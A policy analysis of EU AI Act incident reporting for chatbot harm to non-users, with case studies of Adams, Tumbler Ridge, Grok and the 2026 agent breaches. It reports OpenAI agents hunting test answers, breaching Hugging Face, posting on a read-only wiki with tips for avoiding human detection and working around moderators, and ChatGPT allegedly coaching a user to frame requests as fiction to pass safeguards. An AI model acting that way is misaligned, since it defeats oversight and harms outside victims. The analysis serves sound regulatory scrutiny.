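Developers have good reasons to be careful with reports from outsiders. A man might falsely claim that his former wife is planning to poison him with a chatbot's help, in the hope that the company will close her account or read her messages. A relative may be honest but wrong about what a chatbot said. Anyone can now also use a chatbot to write a hundred convincing complaints in an afternoon.

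But developers can check many of these claims against their own records. If the sister photographed a conversation, the same words should be in her brother's account. If they aren't, the developer has reason to wait for more evidence before going further, though she may still be telling the truth, because he may have deleted the conversation or used another company's app.

A company could reasonably require stronger evidence for each more intrusive step. Recording a report should require almost none, and a coherent account with a date could be enough to preserve a conversation. Before an employee reads the conversation, the company could ask for something specific, such as a photograph or a police reference number. It should not close a user's account on a stranger's accusation alone. The former wife would then lose little if her husband's report was false, while the sister's photographs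 would justify a proper investigation.

This work need not be very expensive. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 outside reports a year and spends 15 minutes on a first review of each. That takes 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time employees, compared with just over 200 for the automated search described earlier. Even ten times as many reports would need only about 15 people for the first review. Full investigations would take longer, but most reports would not need one.

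The AI Office requires people who complain to give their names. This discourages some false reports, but it also discourages people who are afraid. For example, a woman may fear that her violent former husband will find out that she has complained about his conversations with the chatbot. Under the amended Act, the developer can ask to see the AI Office's file but the user cannot, and the developer's right does not cover confidential information. She may not know this, however, or may not want to rely on it.

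As a compromise, the AI Office could use the secure inbox technology in the whistleblower tool to question anonymous relatives as well as anonymous employees. It would probably receive more false reports, but it could treat anonymous reports as leads to check and would not have to open proceedings based on one alone.

Some reports will remain unverifiable, for instance because the user has deleted everything, but they can still be useful together. If ten people who do not know one another report that a chatbot agreed with a user that a relative was stealing, the developer has good reason to search its records for that pattern. It should first check whether the ten people had all read the same newspaper story.

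## What must be reported, by when, and what did the first reports show?

A signatory to the Code of Practice must send the AI Office an initial report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline depends on the kind of harm. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed to the European Commission in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The victims were outside organisations, not users, and the agents had entered or misused their computers. In both of the OpenAI cases described below, someone outside the company seems to have noticed the trouble first.

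### Nine items of information

Measure 9.2 of the AI Office's Code lists nine items that signatories must track, document and report. The second column of the table, which is not part of the Code, shows who is likely to have the information when a user has harmed someone else.

| Item | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or the best approximation | The victim or the police for the harm, the developer for the conversations |
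| 2. The harm and the victim or affected group | The victim, relatives, doctors or the police |
| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident | Nobody alone |
| 4. The model involved | The developer |
| 5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement | The developer, and sometimes a victim with screenshots |
| 6. The signatory's response so far and its plans | The developer |
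| 7. What the signatory recommends that the authorities do | The developer |
| 8. A root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around | The developer |
| 9. Connected patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses | The developer |

The initial report must contain the first seven items. The root cause analysis and the patterns can follow later.

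A developer can fill in most of this from its own records, but not the parts about the harm. If a woman dies after her husband follows a chatbot's advice about her medicines, the developer can describe the model's answers but may not know what she took or when she fell ill. Signatories need to provide information only "to the best of their knowledge", and they record what they do not yet have. But they must investigate an incident's effects as well as its causes. That is a good reason to contact the family, although the Code does not expressly require it.

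Signatories redact information that other EU law protects, which could include parts of the husband's conversation. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for the initial report:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights
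- **10 days** for a person's death
- **15 days** for serious harm to someone's health, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

The order probably reflects how quickly the authorities may need to step in. They may still be able to stop an attack on a power grid from spreading, but they can't undo a death. Ten days is still a long time if the chatbot that encouraged one killing keeps talking to other users in the same way.

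Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. A developer that first learns of its model's involvement in a killing from a relative's letter a year later can still report it on time. The AI Office's Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define the term.

After the initial report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days after it is resolved. If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in one report, but the deadlines for the first incident apply. It must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

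These periods come from the Code. Article 55 only requires developers to report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline. The AI Office could still use the Code's deadlines to judge whether a delay is undue.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, developers can use it to show compliance with Article 55, and its fields are based on the information the Code requires. The template is separate from the draft guidance on high-risk systems.

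A developer can report a death and still maintain that its chatbot did not cause it, because the AI Office's Code requires a report once there is reasonable suspicion, even without proof. This removes one reason for staying silent, but reporting does not give the developer immunity. If the root cause analysis describes a safeguard that failed, the AI Office can ask why it failed and whether the developer should have known.

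GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying out a stronger protection, safe harbours, to encourage companies to report early and candidly. The effect on people outside the company would depend largely on what a safe harbour covered. It could reasonably protect a developer from a fine for what it reveals in a prompt report, but it should not reduce what the developer owes to someone who was injured. Otherwise, a company could limit its liability to a victim by reporting the incident to the EU.

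### An example with dates

Suppose a man in Porto kills his neighbour on 20 February 2027. On 1 March the victim's daughter writes to a leading chatbot's developer, which has signed the Code. She says the man believed her father was poisoning him, and she copies out part of a chatbot's answer that the man had texted to her father. On 4 March the developer's staff find the conversation.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
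|---|---|
| 1 March | The daughter's message arrives |
| 4 March | Staff find the conversation |
| 11 March | Initial report due, if awareness began with the message |
| 14 March | Initial report due, if awareness began with the conversation; the developer files it |
| 11 April | First update due |
| 9 May | Second update due |
| 20 May | The incident is resolved |
| 19 July | Final report due |

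The developer can defend the later date by arguing that a stranger's message is only an allegation. The daughter might have confused its chatbot with another company's, and until 4 March the staff had seen nothing that linked their model to the man.

But the earlier date seems right here. The daughter supplied a name, a date and a quotation, which is enough for a reasonable suspicion. If the period began only once the developer had confirmed everything, a company could postpone its deadline by searching slowly, or avoid reporting altogether by never searching. By contrast, a developer that received a message saying only "your chatbot killed my father" would need some time to find out what the writer meant, though it could not leave the message unread for a month.

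A cautious developer would avoid the dispute by filing on 11 March. The initial report is allowed to be incomplete, so the developer could state that it had found the conversation a week earlier and was still analysing it. Filing then has little downside, whereas waiting three more days might be a breach.

The developer has more freedom over the date of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks related to it. Nobody can rectify the father's death, so resolution depends on the measures against further risk. In the example, the developer changes the model by 20 May so that it stops endorsing accusations of poisoning. The daughter has no say in whether that is enough. The Code also sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so the updates could continue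 for years.

The developer must keep its record of the daughter's message until at least March 2032, and the final report until at least July 2032 if it files on the last day. This five-year retention period could matter if the man's trial or a civil claim takes a long time.

### Finding a conversation in someone else's account

Finding the conversation would probably take more than three days, because the daughter has no access to the man's account and he may have registered under a nickname.

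The developer could instead search for the words she copied, but chatbots use the same sentences in many conversations. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and a sentence such as "It makes sense that you no longer feel safe at home" appears in one in a million of them, a search covering 20 weeks would return 2,000 conversations. Her father's surname or the name of his street would narrow the search much more, so the developer should ask her for details like these that the man is likely to have typed.

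A wrong match also does harm. If staff open the account of another man with the same name, they read his private conversations and may report him to the authorities in connection with a killing. Requiring two independent details to match, such as the father's name and the date of the text message, would make this mistake unlikely.

Sometimes the developer cannot find the conversation, because the user deleted it or used an app that another company built on the developer's model. Even then, the quotation and the killing could justify a report. The developer would note that it had not found the conversation, and the AI Office could decide whether to ask the other company.

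### The Hugging Face breach

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI ran the agents and had their records, so no such search was necessary. OpenAI still had to connect those records with what was happening on someone else's computers.

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, was the main victim of the July breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. On the way, they took control of part of someone else's application on Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI's first public statement (2026), updated on 28 July, adds that its models accessed four accounts on four publicly available services during the incident.

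Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion first and stopped it, and the company announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious use of credentials inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI staff connected the agents with the breach at Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public.

The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies informed them of their incidents before these became public. If the officials meant before OpenAI's own announcement, OpenAI told them on 20 or 21 July. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack would have been 25 July, counting from 20 July. But this was a briefing, and neither side has published the date of a formal report.

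In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July. What the team saw was at most a near miss, so the Code did not require OpenAI to report it separately. GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. This case supports that recommendation, because a report in late May could have prompted questions roughly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

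### The German-language wiki

The other OpenAI incident affected a much smaller victim, DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board to exchange test answers and tips for avoiding human detection. They had permission only to read the site, but they found a way to post on it.

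Sources differ on the number of posts, perhaps because they count slightly different things. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) gives about 18,000 messages, SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, counts more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. By any of these figures, the agents made hundreds of times as many edits in about two months as people had made in a decade.

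The site's moderators began deleting pages in June, according to Nolan, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the other agents on a backup page. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so the moderators had a much better clue to the source than most victims of a chatbot's user would have. Yet the incident became public only on 4 September, when the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on it.

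The date OpenAI learned of the incident is harder to establish. According to Satter, who covered the story for Reuters, company officials knew weeks before the researchers' report and kept it quiet. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI web addresses viewed the wiki. They inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI may have known by early summer. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September without saying when it had learned of it, and denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet.

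The Code does not say whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. An engineer who stops a misbehaving test may never think of reporting it to the EU, and the legal department may not hear of it until much later. If only senior management's knowledge counted, a large company could gain weeks because its staff did not pass the news on. A better rule would start the reporting period when any employee whose job includes monitoring or security has enough information to suspect a serious incident.

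On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the takeover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to AFP. He did not disclose when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, so it could have come weeks before the researchers published or the weekend after.

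A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found other small sites besides the wiki where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages or shared data without authorisation.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration that left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the mistake occurred at Irregular, a company helping Anthropic with the tests.

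The models gained access to three organisations by fairly simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords. These organisations had no part in the tests, so they were clearly non-users. Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed them before going public. This suggests the leading developers will tell the regulator about a serious breach once they have connected it to their own models.

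### Did these incidents have to be reported?

Signatories to the Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches as well as the harms listed in Article 3(49), so the Hugging Face breach was almost certainly reportable under it. A developer that had not signed could argue that it had to report only if the intrusion had seriously harmed property or had infringed an obligation that protects a fundamental right, for instance by exposing personal data.

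An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, which raises a more difficult issue. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market. On that view, a company might not have to report a break-in by a prototype.

But the Code commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes testing. The prototype also acted with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as an internal-only model and which copied some of the private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

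A European Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. This approach makes sense for victims, because an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. But the Act supports it less clearly, and Punto Informatico expects it to lead to legal disputes.

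Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch warn that future incidents may escape the duty, and the facts of this case also suggest how easily that could happen. If the prototype had acted alone, or the agents had broken into a company with no connection to the EU market, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

The wiki incident probably did not meet the definition. The agents evaded a restriction and resisted the moderators, but they stole nothing, and people could delete the agents' posts because anyone may edit the site, so this was hardly serious harm to property. The incident might count as a cybersecurity breach, but probably not a serious one.

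OpenAI seems to have seen it similarly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed its developer's intentions. The Code sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches but none for misalignment. After the wiki case became public, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents.

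The Next Web calls OpenAI's filing the first serious-incident report since enforcement began. In his published remarks, however, Regnier called it only an "incident report" and did not say which duty it fell under. OpenAI may therefore have reported the wiki incident voluntarily, either from caution or because it expected the story to come out.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office began with general questions. It apparently sent its first requests for information in August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers took effect, but the published dates are confusing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed in mid-October that OpenAI and Anthropic had been sent requests. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent requests on the advice of its scientific experts, whom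 Virkkunen had convened on 9 October.

Virkkunen's October and November accounts may describe the same step. In October she listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November she said the initial requests to the largest companies concerned the use of outside experts to test models and the monitoring of models after release. The companies had answered, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

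The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* instead dates the requests about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's own account seems more reliable for the November questions, but there may have been an earlier round.

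The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Virkkunen explained the November questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies always have to report an incident, but the law requires them to report only serious ones.

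Some members of the European Parliament want the AI Office to rely less on companies' self-reporting. Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the Parliament's working group on AI, argued that the office should obtain access to models and evaluate them itself, according to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*. Such tests might show that a model tends to break out of its restrictions, but the AI Office would not have learned from them that it had done so on DSEwiki, where moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June. A simple way for website owners to report suspicious agents to the AI Office might have cost less and brought the case to light well before September.

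### What remains secret

None of the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed with the Commission have been published, nor have the companies' answers about victims in the EU. The public does not know how many reports there were, when they arrived, or whether the AI Office regarded any of them as reports of serious incidents. OpenAI chose to release a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face breach, but the Code requires developers to report only to the authorities. GovAI notes that the EU rules also do not oblige developers to share lessons with one another or let independent investigators examine what happened.

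Some of this secrecy is justified. A report on a cyberattack may describe weaknesses that others could still exploit, and one on a killing may quote a disturbed man's private conversations. Companies may also write more frankly if they know journalists will not read the reports. These reasons do not apply to basic figures. Without naming anybody, the AI Office could publish the number of reports each year, the type of harm, and how long companies took to report incidents after learning of them.

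Secrecy also prevents the people harmed from correcting errors in the reports. The daughter in Porto knows far more about her father's death than the developer does, but she will not see the developer's report. If it gives the wrong date for the first threat or leaves out the text message, she cannot correct it. The AI Office could ask her, but only if the developer names her in the report or she writes to the AI Office herself.

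## What happened in known cases of chatbot harm to non-users?

In the four best-documented cases, the developer held the conversations or images that could connect its chatbot to the harm, but relatives, journalists or people on social media made the connection public. Three are the killing of Suzanne Adams in 2025, the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the sexualised images that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the fourth, a mother sued OpenAI over the suicide of her son, who was himself the user.

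All four cases happened before August 2026, when the AI Office could first enforce the EU duties, and three happened in North America. They are compared here as if each had occurred in the EU after that date and the developer had signed the Code. Much of the evidence about the conversations comes from lawsuits, whose claims remain allegations until a court tests them.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

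In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother in Connecticut and then himself. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes two lawsuits against OpenAI, one filed by his mother's estate on 11 December 2025 and the other by Soelberg's own estate on 29 December.

Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT presented a household quarrel to him as evidence of a plot. Soelberg had switched off the printer belonging to his mother, Adams, because it blinked when he walked past, and she was upset. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was tracking him through "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". He then came to believe that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

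His relatives had noticed that he was isolated and increasingly paranoid, but not how much he relied on ChatGPT. According to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability* (the headline is wrong, as nobody was shot), his son learned of this reliance after the deaths. He found videos on social media in which his father scrolled through long exchanges with the chatbot.

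OpenAI had Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT. When Soelberg's estate sued, lawyers were still seeking the transcripts from the days before the killing. NewsX's *Elon Musk Vs Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full history, and that the exchanges Soelberg had published do not show him discussing the killing. The published exchanges are therefore better evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion than that it influenced his decision to kill.

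OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the court filings, according to LifeSiteNews' *ChatGPT blamed in lawsuit after son killed his mother, himself*. The company also said ChatGPT is designed to calm distressed users and encourage them to seek help from other people. There is no public record of OpenAI reporting the killing to any authority.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the killing under the EU duties. Soelberg's estate alleges that it would not have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that Soelberg's mental health had been declining since his divorce in 2018, but his own videos would make it hard to deny the "reasonable likelihood" that the Code requires. If OpenAI had first learned of ChatGPT's role from the lawsuit of 11 December, its initial report would have been due on 21 December, more than four months after the deaths.

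### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself.

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about violence, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company considered telling the police but found no "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral. It banned the account instead. About a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's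 ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

OpenAI's staff contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal force, only after learning of the shooting. The public learned of the banned account from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Jones and Acharya report in *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* that the police had also removed guns from the home and later returned them. A referral in June might have led officers to look at the household again, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

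OpenAI has not published the conversations. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that ChatGPT had given the Tumbler Ridge shooter tactical advice about mass killings. According to CityNews' summary of the report, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the chatbot also told her, on her second account, to present her requests as fiction to get past its safeguards. OpenAI did not answer repeated requests for comment. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a further media allegation, that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapons accessories. If these reports are accurate, the failure on the second account was worse than the decision not to call the police, because the model helped someone OpenAI had already judged too dangerous to keep as a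 user.

The EU duties would not have required a report in June 2025, because the conversations were at most a near miss. After the deaths, OpenAI would probably have had to report within ten days of connecting its model with the attack. The banned account alone was fairly weak evidence of a connection, since it had been closed for eight months, but the second account was stronger evidence. OpenAI disclosed the second account on 26 February, so a report would have been due by 8 March at the latest if the conversations on it resembled those that Mother Jones described.

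#### OpenAI's new rules for police referrals

OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter on 26 February that it had tightened its referral rules several months earlier. It said it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if staff discovered it now, as quoted in Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026).

The new rules account for users who do not mention a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural specialists help review difficult cases. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the company also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

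The change concerning targets and dates is probably the most important. A person considering an attack may talk about violence for months before choosing a day, so a rule that requires an imminent threat leaves very little time to act.

In October OpenAI announced further restrictions. ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks to users of any age, and respond more cautiously if recent chats showed warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company planned to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence.

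### A warning before harm and a report after it

A developer that warns the police is trying to stop a particular person, so it has to identify the user and act on what the user might do. An incident report to the AI Office concerns harm that has already happened and can often leave out the user's name.

If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, officers could have visited the house and asked about guns. The AI Office could not have done that with the same information, but after the shooting it could have asked OpenAI how many other banned users had opened new accounts, which is outside a local police officer's role.

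An unnecessary incident report wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary warning to the police may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. So it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a warning than for a report, but less sense to treat one as a substitute for the other. A company that called the police before a killing would still have to report the killing to the AI Office, and the Code's incident measures do not require a company to warn the police.

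OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown by country or type of threat. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company also gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules increased the number.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The number of users OpenAI refers to the police would be more informative alongside the number of those users the police considered dangerous and the number of people who hurt someone without having been referred. OpenAI can't calculate either figure without information from the police. If officers told the company the outcome of each referral, it would also learn of some serious incidents that it must report.

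### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok harmed people, including children, when others used it to alter their photographs. A person could be harmed without an account with X or xAI, because someone else could upload their picture.

The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit images on X, including those that others had posted. Users could also ask the @Grok account in a public thread to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result in the thread. Some users got sexual images past the filters by using apparently innocent words such as "floss".

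Anyone who read these threads could see the harm, so the public knew about it at least as early as the companies did. X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December, and X said this followed public concerns. The companies began searching for such images that day, but xAI did not block requests for them on the @Grok account until 8 January, or in the standalone Grok app until 14 January. The commissioner considered this too slow.

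The companies held the prompts and the images but could not say how many people had been affected. X reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not produce a reliable count for the standalone app. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images worldwide in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

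These figures measure different things, and X also removed posts it found in its own searches. But if only 1% of the three million images concerned people in Canada, the 126 posts would equal less than half of one per cent of those 30,000 images, and user reports alone would have missed almost all of them.

The companies also underestimated the risk before release. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. X did not extend its assessment to the new image model until March 2026, after the scandal.

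Both companies rejected the commissioner's conclusions and argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. They nonetheless added filters, restricted image generation for non-paying users, and began proactive checks. X said that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the starting total. The companies refused to suspend the image tool while they demonstrated that the safeguards worked.

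Under the EU duties, a report would have been due on 12 January, 15 days after 28 December. The images plausibly infringed data-protection obligations on a large scale, so they would meet even the Commission's strict reading of the fundamental-rights category. However, Grok combines several models, and xAI could contest the duty to report by arguing that the one that produces images does not itself carry systemic risk, even if the one that writes the answers does. That argument would be unattractive because the user sees a single chatbot, but the Act's threshold applies to models.

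### What the authorities did

The EU and British investigations described here concern Grok. Canadian authorities dealt with both Grok and Tumbler Ridge.

#### The European Union

The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In early January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation.

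The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main issues. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal images and gender-based violence. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing functions that greatly changed those risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the relevant provisions as Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act.

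These articles concern how a platform manages risk, so the Commission does not have to prove what happened to each person in the images. It also cannot use the articles to find out whether xAI should have reported an incident under the AI Act.

The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument is persuasive for the @Grok account, which posts directly on X, but harder to apply to images that someone makes in the standalone app and never shares on X.

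X has so far faced no penalty for Grok under the Digital Services Act. The €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricted access for researchers. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one other fine under the Act, against the shopping platform Temu. The order to keep the Grok documents expires at the end of December 2026, so the Commission will need to extend it or secure the evidence by then.

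#### The United Kingdom

Ofcom, the British media regulator, acted faster. It contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 12 January, Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly once they know about it.

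The Act covers images that people share on X, whether a person or a chatbot made them. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom has said it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service in this case. A woman pictured in such an image therefore has less protection if the man who made it keeps it on his phone than if he posts it.

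In October Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography and concentrated on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator will give a further update before the end of the year. Ofcom could eventually fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, no longer lets users in Britain view, generate or share pornographic content in the standalone Grok app. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) also notes an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

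#### Canada

Canada's privacy commissioner opened the case on 15 January under PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, without waiting for a victim to complain. On 11 June, the commissioner published findings that both companies had broken the law by processing people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

Canadian privacy law suits non-users well because it protects anyone whose personal information a company handles. The commissioner expressly included Canadians who do not use X or Grok. But BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* explains that the commissioner cannot force the companies to comply, which makes the remedy weak. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved when the findings came out. The companies agreed to independent audits, which may eventually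 show whether the new safeguards work.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and threatened legislation. The RCMP is still investigating. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, alleging that the company had a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. Survivors and witnesses have also sued. After the Mother Jones article, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies and the people who run them responsible.

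### A mother's lawsuit over her son's death

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide in November 2025, and his mother sued OpenAI. According to LifeSiteNews, an advocacy site, she alleges that the chatbot described death to him as peaceful and turned his favourite childhood book into a "suicide lullaby".

She is relevant here as a non-user only because she reported the harm. OpenAI had the conversations on record, but her lawsuit brought them to public attention, and there is no public record of an earlier report to a regulator. Under the EU duties, the case would be fairly straightforward if the quotations are genuine, because the conversations were directly about his death.

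Other parents have done the same. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. If a user confides only in the chatbot on the night of their death, the developer may be the only one who has the information in time, and parents could report the harm only afterwards, even through a perfect reporting channel. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

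### The four cases compared

| | Adams | Tumbler Ridge | Grok | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | The user's mother, and the user | Eight people whom the user killed, and the user | People in the images, including children | The user |
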